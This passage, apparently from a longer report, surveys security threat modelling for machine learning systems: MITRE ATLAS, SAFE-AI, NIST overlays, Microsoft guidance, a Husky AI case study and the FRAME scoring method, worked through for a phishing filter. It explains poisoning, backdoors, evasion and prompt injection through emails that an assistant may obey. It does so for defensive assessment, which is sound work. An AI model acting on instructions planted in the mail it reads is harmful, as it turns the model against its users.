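Since version 5.0.0, techniques also carry a maturity level, which records the evidence behind them. MITRE uses "feasible", for example, for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting. A company can filter the matrix by maturity and deal first with attacks that have worked outside the laboratory. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases and built an interactive knowledge graph for searching the catalogue. It has since released an AI agent that uses the graph to answer questions about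 ATLAS.

Maturity is still a fact about the technique, so a company has to work out for itself whether its own product is exposed.

### From a catalogue entry to an assessor's question

*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE (2025), connects ATLAS to a checklist. The paper is for security staff who work with NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies generally use. NIST had not yet revised that catalogue for AI, so *SAFE-AI* picks out 100 existing controls that AI may affect.

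They divide a system into four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software), the AI model and the AI data. For each of 40 threats, they describe the concern, the relevant controls for each element, the residual risk and a related ATLAS technique. Assessors check the controls using a separate table of interview questions and expected answers.

An assessor who started from poisoning could follow it like this:

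| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data |
| SAFE-AI threat | Data poisoning |
| Affected element | AI data |
| Control | SI-10, Information Input Validation |
| Question | How does the organisation check that nobody has tampered with the training data? |
| Expected answer | Hashes and other ways to detect changes to the data |

This improves on a list of controls alone because the assessor can explain why each question matters. A manager who wants to drop "data sources" can look up the attack and its case studies here, whereas Microsoft's assessment gives only a warning about undesirable data.

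The answer at the end of the chain is a poor defence for the phishing filter, though. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It protects the training set from an intruder who edits it. But if an attacker emails a poisoned message to the company, the message is already poisoned when it arrives, so its hash will always match.

Another control for the same threat, SI-04 (System Monitoring), gives the assessor a second chance to find the filter's problem. It includes a question about how the system ensures that data "was not pre-poisoned prior to acquisition". The expected answer is "The system detects pre-poisoning through [methods]", and the organisation fills in the brackets, but Kressel and colleagues give no criterion for judging the methods it names.

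They do give a fuller answer under SI-04 for the AI model. The organisation should have people label a set of test data, compare the model's results with those labels, and investigate any deviation as a possible sign of poisoning. An assessor could miss this advice, because the row for data poisoning assigns SI-04 only to the AI data. The method would miss a backdoor unless the test data contained the trigger.

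Evasion gets less attention than poisoning. Kressel and colleagues list three controls for it, all on the platform rather than the model: monitoring accounts for unusual use, detecting unsanctioned information, and validating inputs. In the residual risk column, they concede that "Carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent". Their controls for indirect prompt injection are more useful. They include least privilege, which limits the damage from a successful injection by giving the AI component only the access it needs.

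The residual risk column fills one of the gaps in the Foundation's form, but Kressel and colleagues wrote it before anyone had applied a control to a particular product. An agency can use it to see what controls tend to miss, but still has to work out how much risk remains in its own system. Some entries seem to come from one earlier project. The row on evasion mentions forms that arrive without "an IRS gatekeeper", a reference to the US tax agency, and another row describes a threat to Google DocumentAI. An assessor of a phishing filter would have to work out whether and how these remarks apply to email.

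Unlike the Foundation's Section 17, NIST's process gives agencies a place to record their decisions. An assessment leads to a report and then a plan of action with milestones, so a missing control can become a task with a deadline. Kressel and colleagues leave this part unchanged. But their list of threats is from April 2025, and MITRE has updated ATLAS many times since, so an agency that relies on the list alone will miss the newer attacks on AI agents.

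### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on control overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to particular kinds of system. It plans overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it took its present name on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

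The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In an annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project page still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline from January 2026.

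The outline contains 11 sample controls and a longer list of candidates. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, and adds guidance for predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants' CVs. CV screening resembles the phishing filter because members of the public write the inputs and the organisation updates the model from the results.

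Each sample control cites attacks from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so an organisation can trace the control to a threat. But the mapping is rough. For instance, NIST describes real-time monitoring as a way to detect evasion but does not list the identifier for evasion beside it.

One sample control, SA-11(02), is threat modelling. It is not among the standard controls for moderate-impact systems, so those controls don't require an agency to analyse how someone could attack its particular model. If NIST keeps SA-11(02) in the final overlay, assessors will have a reason to ask for a threat model, though they could still mark the control as present even if the threat model is bad.

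### What a gap analysis can find

A gap analysis compares the controls a product has with those on a list. Suppose the phishing filter's owner carries out Microsoft's assessment and finds 14 of the 16 controls in place. The company does not verify its datasets with hashes and has no plan for recovering the filter after an attack. These findings are useful because each could become a task for a named person, and next year's assessor can check whether that person did it. Microsoft also recommends documenting any guidance that the company cannot follow for business reasons, so that a decision to leave a gap open is at least on record.

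Nobody has yet sent the filter a hostile email. Suppose the red team now sends it 500 altered phishing messages and 60 get through, an attack success rate of 12%. The company then introduces hashes and writes a recovery plan. It now has all 16 controls, but if the red team repeats the test, about 60 messages will get through again, because neither measure affects how the filter classifies a message. The recovery plan may still be worth having, since it could shorten an outage.

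The checklist may also count a control as missing when its absence matters little. For example, a company that never retrains its filter has little need for a procedure for approving new data sources, but the checklist still counts the lack of one as a gap.

Some of the controls call for tests. Kressel and colleagues include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, among their 100 controls. They also provide a question about how the organisation evaluates its models against adversarial attacks, but the expected answer is only that it does so regularly "by [methods]", with no mention of the results. On the day Microsoft released its assessment, it also released an update to Counterfit, a free tool that runs evasion, extraction, inference and inversion attacks against a model. A company could use Counterfit to measure how well its model withstands these attacks, which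 the checklist cannot do, but it would have to add its own field for the results.

A list of separate controls also hides how weaknesses combine. In its remarks on likelihood, Microsoft tells organisations to study their network and pipeline diagrams, because an attacker might compromise an outward-facing part of the system and work backwards from there. None of the 16 controls requires tracing such a route. Microsoft refers developers to its separate guidance on threat modelling for that.

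## Threat modelling of a machine learning system, step by step

Microsoft published guidance on threat modelling for AI two years before it released the checklist. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added new questions and a list of attacks to the company's ordinary method. Security engineers and data scientists seldom have the same skills, and the guidance lets them discuss attacks on a model without learning each other's jobs.

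The ordinary method starts with the data-flow diagram and STRIDE check described earlier. Analysts then judge the impact and likelihood of each threat, plan countermeasures and record the residual risk of any threat they accept, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). Some threat types don't apply to some elements. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, give this mapping:

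| Element | Threat types to consider |
|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | All six |

The phishing filter has two outside parties, two processes, two data stores and about seven data flows, so its analysts would have to consider 43 combinations (2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 7 × 3). These include poisoning, but evasion still doesn't clearly fit any of them.

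### Assuming that the training data is compromised

Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised their training data and the organisation that supplied it. The team therefore has to include the training store, and the machines that hold it, in the threat model. To plan for detection and recovery, it has to establish who can contribute data, how it would know that someone had poisoned the data, and whether it could trace a bad example to the point where it entered, remove it, and go back to an earlier version of the model. In one question, Marshall and colleagues ask the team to take the attacker's side and work out how it would poison its own sources of data to harm a competitor.

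The team also considers what it would take to make the model shut out legitimate users, and whether another company could build a harmful product on top of the model. It then collects news stories about attacks on similar products and works out what the same attacks would do to its own.

Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or reduce it and many teams trained on public data that nobody had checked. Yet Microsoft's 2021 starter matrix rates the likelihood of poisoning as low. Both views can be right, since a rare attack can still have no good defence. But a team that read only the matrix would probably deal with evasion first, while one that read only Marshall and colleagues' guidance would start with its training data.

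### Eleven threats and their mitigations

The second half of the guidance describes 11 threats, with mitigations, severity levels and parallels from traditional security. These are some of the entries, in the terms used here:

| Threat | One suggested mitigation | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion that produces an answer the attacker chose | Training on attacked examples | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
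| Evasion that produces any wrong answer | Same kind of training | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Poisoning aimed at particular examples | Daily checks for changes in the training data | A compromised machine inside the network | Critical |
| Inversion | Limits on queries | Covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive data |
| Membership inference | Differential privacy | A privacy matter | None given |
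| Extraction | Rounded confidence scores | Information disclosure | Important or Moderate |
| Flaws in ordinary software | Normal secure development | The same flaws | Up to Critical |

The parallels help security engineers, who already know what a compromised machine is and who to contact about it. The severity levels are less useful because most of them are the same for every product. For example, evasion towards a chosen answer is rated critical even for a product that only sorts pictures of dogs.

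Some of the mitigations are also weak against a determined attacker. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum time between queries to slow down anyone searching for a change that fools the model. But a recent technique might need 1,000 queries, which would take under three hours even with a ten-second wait between them. An attacker with a copy of the model can search offline, and Marshall and colleagues point out that this may leave no traffic for the defender to notice.

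For poisoning, they recommend removing training examples that look out of place, because they assume poisoned examples are outliers. This might catch spam stuffed with long runs of ordinary words, but someone planting a backdoor in the phishing filter would write messages that look like normal mail. Many of the other mitigations are defences from research papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team defeated 13 defences, which is a reason not to rely on these mitigations. Marshall and colleagues acknowledged the limits of Microsoft's expertise, describing differential privacy as a young field at the company and recommending research before its products relied on it.

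Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, credit Adam Shostack with the four questions that practitioners ask. Shostack reviewed Microsoft's guidance in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover evasion attacks without special training, which is a good argument for a separate list of attacks on models. But he also showed how a list can mislead without a diagram. In a companion document, Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, and states that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and noticed that the attacker could alter a copy of the X-ray, but would need write access to the clinic's image store for the model to read that copy.

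He was puzzled by the advice to view trust boundaries differently, because analysts should already be tracking the boundary around training data. He also worried that the many review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling to a security adviser at the end of a project, so he put some of the questions in the future tense. Teams would then ask "how will you know?" about poisoned data while they could still change the design.

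### Microsoft's 2026 guidance for generative systems and agents

The 2019 guidance barely covers products that take instructions in ordinary language. In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), Microsoft gives three reasons why generative systems need different treatment. The same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow instructions wherever the instructions appear, and agents have tools and memory through which one failure can quickly cause others.

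Microsoft now has teams start with what they want to protect, including things a data-flow diagram doesn't show, such as users' trust. Teams also decide which actions the system must never take. For the mail assistant described earlier, one rule might be that it never forwards mail outside the company without a person's approval.

The most important change to the diagram is to show how the system assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. The assistant's prompt might combine the developer's instructions, the user's request, several emails and notes from earlier sessions. Microsoft treats this assembly as a security boundary. The emails can contain text written by strangers, and the model may follow instructions in that text. On an ordinary diagram, an analyst might mark no boundary between the company's mail store and its model, since the company owns both.

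Microsoft also rejects the common practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. It says impact alone should decide which risks come first, while likelihood should decide the kind of response, with automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. It argues that a one-in-a-million failure can still happen thousands of times a day, which is true of a product with billions of daily interactions. But a company whose assistant handles 10,000 requests a day would see such a failure about once every 100 days, and might reasonably give priority to a moderate weakness that attackers exploit every day.

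The mitigations limit the damage when the model does something wrong, for example by restricting its tools, marking untrusted text, and requiring approval for irreversible actions. Microsoft regards some residual risk as normal for a system that doesn't behave the same way each time. Traditional threat modelling also includes recording residual risk in its last step, so Microsoft's claim that it assumes teams can remove risks completely is unfair.

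The new guidance also covers accidents, such as users who accept a wrong answer because it sounds expert. It has no numbered attacks, severity levels or worked example, so a team would need to get a list of attacks elsewhere, perhaps from MITRE ATLAS. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* that STRIDE alone would not be enough.

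### A small example: Husky AI

Husky AI is a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows a husky. A security blogger built it to practise attacks on. In Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, the blogger draws a diagram of the system and uses it to decide which attacks to try.

The main assets are the training and test pictures, the public web interface, the stored model, the development notebook, a key for Microsoft's Bing search service, and the engineers' remote login accounts. Judging by the threats on the list, data crosses into more trusted parts of the system in at least three places. Training pictures arrive from Bing, visitors upload pictures for the model to classify, and engineers connect to the machines from outside.

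The blogger drew the diagram in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which automatically proposed 96 threats. Many were repetitive, but the blogger valued the tool for raising problems that people forget. The published list has 19 threats, each with its STRIDE categories, a description, the state of its mitigation, and a note on how a red team could test it. Six of them give a fair idea of the whole:

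| Threat | STRIDE categories | State of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor tries pictures until the model wrongly answers "husky" | Tampering | None; a limit on queries would help |
| An attacker changes the stored training pictures | Tampering | Partial |
| An attacker changes the model file | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak |
| An attacker changes the model file and denies it | Repudiation | None |
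| A malformed picture exploits a bug in the image-processing software | Tampering, elevation of privilege | None |
| An attacker steals an engineer's login keys | Elevation of privilege, information disclosure | Considered mitigated |

Twelve of the 19 threats are ordinary security problems that could affect almost any web service, such as stolen keys, malicious code libraries, deleted files and missing logs. The other seven concern the model, its data or its answers, but five of those require the attacker to break into a machine or intercept a connection first. Only two could come through the public interface without a break-in. One is poisoning through mislabelled uploads, which the blogger included only for completeness, because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads. The other is evasion by trial and error, which Husky AI had no defence against.

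This supports the last point in Marshall and colleagues' list, that attacking the ordinary software beneath a model is still easier than attacking its learning. A team that focused only on adversarial examples would leave most of Husky AI's weaknesses unaddressed.

The blogger had trouble classifying evasion for the same reason as the analysts of the phishing filter. The post classes it as spoofing in the main text and as tampering in the appendix, while Marshall and colleagues compare it to elevation of privilege. The choice of label does little harm once the threat is on the list, but it would matter to a manager who compared two products by counting threats in each category.

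The list also omits the threat that someone could put misleading pictures of huskies on websites for Bing to find. It does include an attacker who intercepts the training pictures on their way from Bing, and this threat is marked as mitigated because the system encrypts the connection and checks that it is connected to the right server. Those measures don't help if the right server supplies bad pictures. The 2019 guidance would probably have revealed the missing threat, because a team that assumed its data provider was compromised would have had to consider it.

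Separate entries also make it hard to see how threats combine. An attacker who stole an engineer's keys might be able to replace the model file, and without a log of changes nobody could prove who had done it. These threats are listed in three separate entries, and the first is marked as under control. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites a study that found the same weakness when STRIDE was applied to equipment for monitoring power grids. STRIDE worked well on single components but could miss threats that arise only between them.

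Still, the blogger turned nine of the threats into attacks to try, and advises keeping the list in a bug tracker because fixed threats may return.

### The Berryville analysis of a generic system

A team can also start with an existing analysis. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning examine a hypothetical machine learning system with nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model) and outputs. They list risks for each component, then suggest controls.

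They count 78 risks, including ten that affect the whole system, such as a malicious insider. Each has a label like [data:1:poisoning] that a risk record can cite. Two of the risks for the inference algorithm share the number 3, so the actual total is 79, and anyone citing either of those two should include its name as well.

McGraw and colleagues rank these ten highest:

1. Adversarial examples, inputs that make the model give a wrong answer
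2. Data poisoning
3. Manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use
4. Attacks through a model that the team took from elsewhere and adapted
5. Leaks of confidential training data
6. Untrustworthy data sources
7. Results that nobody can reproduce
8. Overfitting, where the model memorises its training data
9. Data that loses or distorts something important when engineers prepare it
10. Direct changes to the model's outputs

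McGraw and colleagues deliberately include both attacks and design flaws in the list because they believe an unreliable system cannot be secure. They put adversarial examples first but suspect the subject gets too much attention. They consider the data a bigger security risk than the learning algorithm.

Shostack also reviewed this work in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, and compared it with Microsoft's approach. STRIDE is a memory aid for analysts who have to find the threats themselves, while the 78 risks are more like a library, which a team would need a longer project to use. He found that some risks overlap, since "data confidentiality" and "storage" both seem to cover stolen data, and that the list mixes things an attacker could do with consequences such as legal trouble. He concluded that the work is "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", although somebody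 could build a tool from it.

A threat model of a generic system is a template in one respect, since every reader gets the same words whatever they are building. McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. The Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning tells readers to assess "the ease and extent" of an attacker's influence on training data. Both documents also give advice on public datasets with known error rates, the periodic cleaning of models, and alarms that people learn to ignore. The Foundation's chairperson recommended the Berryville work to NIST in 2021, so the Foundation may well have taken some of its entries from the Berryville list of risks.

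McGraw and colleagues write that each design deserves its own risk analysis, and that their generic one should give engineers a head start. As an example, they match Google's translation system to the nine components, from the news sites and Wikipedia articles in its training data to the sentences it produces. Their claim that the generic risks will "almost certainly" apply to any specific system is too strong. The third risk on their list requires a model that keeps learning after deployment, and they say that most common systems don't.

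Bing's pictures are Husky AI's raw data, and one risk the generic analysis lists for that component is that an attacker tampers with a data source. Anyone who read that entry would have a good chance of noticing the poisoned websites that the blogger's list leaves out. The analysis would help much less with login keys, because McGraw and colleagues mostly don't cover infrastructure. Their diagram improves on the Foundation's separate entries because its arrows show that whatever enters with the raw data can reach the model, although it cannot show who could put something there.

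### What threat modelling costs and how much it misses

Few studies examine how organisations carry out threat modelling, as Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Much of the evidence on how much effort it takes and how many threats it misses comes from studies of students. Over three years, Scandariato and colleagues had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online.

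In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They attended three lectures, read about 50 pages on the system, and began the analysis in a four-hour supervised session. They then had about ten days to finish. Most teams analysed only part of the system. Two of the researchers separately marked the reports against the catalogue of threats the students had used, and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version that already had controls on who could log in and what each user could do.

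| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, all members together | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour, without writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

Time spent writing up the threats cut the rate in the first two years from 1.8 to 0.9 an hour. The fall in the third year may reflect the larger system, but four teams are too few to establish that.

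Most of the threats the students listed were correct, but on average they missed about two thirds of those that applied. The typical team did worse than this average, with the median team in the first two years finding about 26%. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied but also listed 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 of 60. Spending more hours did not lead to more correct threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

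Scandariato and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might do better, that results from a single system are weak evidence about others, and that the students reported their own hours. For machine learning, the figures could also be too optimistic, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in their catalogue, which covers ordinary software. An analyst could find every threat in such a catalogue and still overlook evasion. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with attacks on a model included.

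The exercise did help the students write more specific security requirements, a benefit these numbers don't measure. In the third year, the students wrote requirements before and after they used STRIDE. At first they assumed that users would log in somehow, but afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and checks for suspicious logins.

A team that is going to miss many threats should at least find the serious ones. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes two industrial case studies comparing ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts consider risk from the start rather than at the end. Both groups found the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE group found twice as many high-priority ones. An earlier report of the same title (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) adds that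 the STRIDE group found more medium- and low-priority threats. These results favour Microsoft's newer advice to begin with what the team wants to protect.

In another variant, analysts examine the interactions between elements rather than the elements themselves, which might catch some threats that arise between components. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the two procedures, and the teams that worked by interaction did better, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). But the researchers did not count missed threats, so the result reflects only how many threats the teams found and how many of those were correct.

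### Whether diagrams help

Drawing and maintaining a data-flow diagram takes time, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, gave 24 master's students questions about the security of two applications. Each student worked on one application with only the code and a short description, and the other with a diagram as well. They averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, an improvement of 41%.

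These diagrams were unusually informative. Software had produced them from the code, with notes on security measures and links to the relevant lines. The questions were also factual, such as whether a connection was encrypted or which service checked permissions, so the students did not have to think of an attack.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied how well people check a finished list of threats. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats and measured how well the students could tell them apart. Some students had both a data-flow diagram and a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. These students thought the data-flow diagram was the more useful of the two, but it made no significant difference to their answers.

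Reviewers may therefore trust a threat model more because it comes with a diagram, without being any better at spotting its mistakes. The experiment tested whether they could recognise a false threat, but not whether they would notice a missing one, which was by far the more common fault among Scandariato's students.

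## FRAME, a questionnaire that produces a ranked list of attacks

Threat modelling takes skill, as the results of Scandariato's students showed. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) tried to automate the part that needs expertise. The owner of a machine learning product describes it, answers 33 questions and receives a list of attacks ranked by risk, each scored from 0 to 10. The owner needs to know how the product works but doesn't need to know about attacks on models.

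Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel believe FRAME is the first practical, automated method of this kind to cover many types of product. They do not cite *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2023), an earlier article from the same university, which extended a tool for tracing sequences of attacks so that it covers machine learning components. The same article introduced a severity score for attacks on models, so scoring them was not new.

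### Thirty-three questions about one attacker

The owner first chooses a threat actor, such as a customer, an employee or an outsider, and answers every question with that person in mind. For the phishing filter, the actor could be an outsider who sends mail and can see which messages arrive. The company would have to complete the questionnaire again to find out what a resentful engineer could do.

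Eleven of FRAME's questions cover the impact of an attack, such as how severe it would be if the attacker copied the model, with answers from "very low" to "very high". Eighteen cover the conditions for an attack, such as how easily the attacker can change the training data, how often the engineers retrain the model, and how much of the model's output the attacker sees. FRAME converts these 29 answers into numbers between 0 and 1. The last four questions record the type of model, its task, its data and its field of use.

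This is more precise than the Foundation's "ease and extent", because the owner has to consider training data, labels, validation and retraining separately. But the answers are still guesses, because an owner who has never tried to poison the filter has little basis for choosing between "easy" and "medium".

To make the form easier to understand, ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the owner's description of the product. Shapira and colleagues expect this to make the answers more accurate and consistent, but they report no test of it, and their own example, a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site, gives some reason for doubt. One question originally had the owner judge how easily the attacker could "compromise the labeling procedure". ChatGPT changed this to how easily the attacker could "influence how reviews are labeled", for instance by giving feedback on whether a review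 is helpful. Any shopper can do that with a click, so an honest owner could answer "hard" to the original and "very easy" to the new version. The new version may well be better, since it mentions a route that the owner could overlook, but it would produce a different score. In another question, about physical attacks, ChatGPT added a note steering the owner towards the answer "not possible".

### The list of attacks and the dataset

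FRAME's list contains 78 attacks. For each one, Shapira and colleagues used the research literature and expert advice to decide which of 18 "feasibility factors" it depends on and which of 11 impacts it has. Fifty-six of the attacks are varieties of poisoning, which differ mainly in what the attacker knows and controls. Only five are varieties of evasion. None is prompt injection, although an owner can select "LLM" (large language model) as a task. The owner of the mail assistant described earlier could complete the form and receive a ranking that omits prompt injection, the most obvious attack on the assistant.

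Shapira and colleagues built a dataset of published results to estimate how often each attack works. They searched selected journals and conferences for papers from 2010 onwards, and used ChatGPT to extract each attack, its target and its success rate. FRAME searches this dataset for records that match the attack and the product. If none match exactly, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives less weight to looser matches.

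FRAME reports that a manual check of 50 randomly chosen records found an average accuracy of 0.8, but it doesn't give the total number of records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, so an email filter has far less relevant evidence than an image classifier. Attacks on availability make up only 4% of the records, which leaves little evidence for ranking them.

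Published success rates also come mostly from laboratory conditions. Researchers choose the model and the data, often give the attacker full knowledge of both (52% of the records are white-box attacks), and are more likely to publish an attack that works. FRAME partly corrects for this with a separate score for how feasible the attack is for the chosen attacker. This score accounts for an attacker's lack of access, but not for other reasons a published attack might work less well on a real product.

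### How FRAME calculates a score

For an attack a, FRAME first multiplies the answers on the factors it depends on:

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the k factors for that attack, and Score(f) is the owner's answer on factor f as a number from 0 to 1. FRAME calculates F twice, with the ease of triggering the attack digitally as one of the factors (sending an email, say) and then with the ease of triggering it physically (putting a sticker on a road sign). It then rescales each result:

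N(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − m) / (M − m)

The small number ε keeps the logarithm defined when F(a) is zero, and m and M are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among attacks of the same type (digital or physical). N is therefore 0 for the least feasible attack of that type and 1 for the most feasible.

The estimated success rate is a weighted average:

R(a) = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

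Bⱼ is the average published success rate among records at the jth level of similarity to the product, wⱼ is the weight for that level, and n is the number of levels used. The likelihood combines the digital (d) and physical (p) versions, and the impact combines the owner's answers on the q impacts, i₁ to i_q, that the attack has:

L(a) = 1 − (1 − N_d(a)R_d(a)) × (1 − N_p(a)R_p(a))

I(a) = 1 − (1 − Score(i₁)) × … × (1 − Score(i_q))

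The final score is S(a) = 10 × L(a) × I(a), with a maximum of 10. Shapira and colleagues print the impact formula without the initial "1 −", which would make the score fall as the harm grew. But they write that the impact score increases with severity, so the omission is probably a misprint.

Finally, FRAME sets the score to zero for some attacks that the product rules out. For example, an attack that relies on confidence scores gets zero if the attacker sees only decisions.

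### Scoring a backdoor by hand

Suppose the owner of the phishing filter wants to assess a backdoor attack by an outsider. The attacker writes the poisoned messages but does not control their labels, and prepares them using a substitute model trained on similar mail. The vendor currently retrains the filter very rarely. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because Shapira and colleagues do not publish the values behind the answers, the weights or ε.

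| Factor | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data | Very easy | 1 |
| Checks on training data | Basic | 0.5 |
| Features designed by hand | Basic | 0.5 |
| Retraining | Very rarely | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning or training from scratch | From scratch | 0.5 |
| Checks on incoming mail | Basic | 0.5 |
| Feedback to the attacker | Decisions only | 0.5 |
| Finding similar data | Medium | 0.6 |
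| Knowledge of the model | Its task only | 0.4 |
| Triggering the attack digitally | Very easy | 1 |

Multiplying these gives F = 0.0015. Let ε be 0.001. Some attacks need feedback from the training process, which this outsider doesn't get, so their F is zero and m = ln(0.001) = −6.91. The most feasible attack is evasion by trial and error, which depends on only four answers in the table (designed features, checks on incoming mail, feedback and the digital trigger). Its F is 0.125, so M = ln(0.126) = −2.07. For the backdoor, ln(0.0025) = −5.99, so N = (−5.99 + 6.91) / (−2.07 + 6.91) = 0.19.

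Suppose the closest published results average 90%, with a weight of 2, and looser matches average 60%, with a weight of 1. Then R = (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. The owner rates the impact of a backdoor as very high (1), and a physical attack is impossible. The score is 10 × 0.19 × 0.8 × 1, or about 1.5.

For comparison, give evasion a success rate of 75% and an impact of 0.8. Extraction depends on the same four answers as evasion and on how easily the attacker can find similar data, so its F is 0.075. Give it a success rate of 60% and an impact of 0.4. Now suppose the vendor switches to weekly retraining and the owner changes that answer from "very rarely" to "often", which is worth 0.8:

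| Attack | Score with rare retraining | Score with weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Extraction | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Backdoor | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The backdoor moves from third to second. This is a real advantage over the fixed ratings in Microsoft's starter matrix.

### What else moves the ranking

The backdoor can also overtake extraction without any change in the product. If "very rarely" were worth 0.4 instead of 0.2, the backdoor would score 2.3. If ε were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, it would score 4.3. Neither choice has anything to do with email, and an owner who disagreed with the ranking couldn't trace the cause without knowing the values.

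The problem affects any method that turns answers into a numerical risk score. A formula that multiplies the answers depends on how much easier "easy" is than "medium", which nothing in the form establishes. *Why questionnaire scores are not measures*, an article from rehabilitation medicine, contrasts body weight, which doctors can measure directly, with a patient's ability in daily activities, which they have to infer from behaviour, including answers on a form. The ease of an attack also has to be inferred, and in FRAME the evidence is mostly the owner's opinion. Someone could check the scale by attacking several products and comparing the results with their owners' answers, but Shapira and colleagues did not attack any of the products in their evaluation.

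The rescaling can also hide improvements. Suppose the phishing filter's owner improves the checks on incoming mail, and the value for that factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Evasion becomes half as feasible but is still the most feasible attack on the list, so N is still 1 and its score is still 6.0. An owner who used the score to track progress would conclude that the new checks had no effect.

For the same reason, scores for different models are not comparable. A well-guarded model and a poorly guarded one both have some attack with N = 1. Yet for a product with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest completing the form for each model and merging the results into one list, ordered by severity. An owner who follows this list could start with the wrong model.

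In FRAME, several medium impacts can add up to a higher score than one high impact. FRAME assigns three impacts to poisoning that attacks availability: wrong outputs for everyone, slower answers and slower training. If the owner rates each as medium (0.6), the combined impact is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94. Evasion scores only 0.8 because it has a single impact, which the owner rated as high. Adding up harms is reasonable in principle, but poisoning that causes wrong answers doesn't necessarily slow anything down.

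### Six products in use

Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six real products. These included traffic steering, which distributes phone traffic across a mobile network, and beam hopping, which chooses the areas a satellite serves at a given moment.

| Product | Threat actor | Attack ranked first | Score | Experts' rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion | 5.984 | 9/10 |
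| Email malware filter | Outsider who sends mail | Evasion | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic steering | Malicious devices on the network | Backdoor | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | Evasion | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Satellite beam hopping | Infected devices | Evasion | 7.389 | 10/10 |
| Product relevance | Seller | Evasion | 5.984 | 8/10 |

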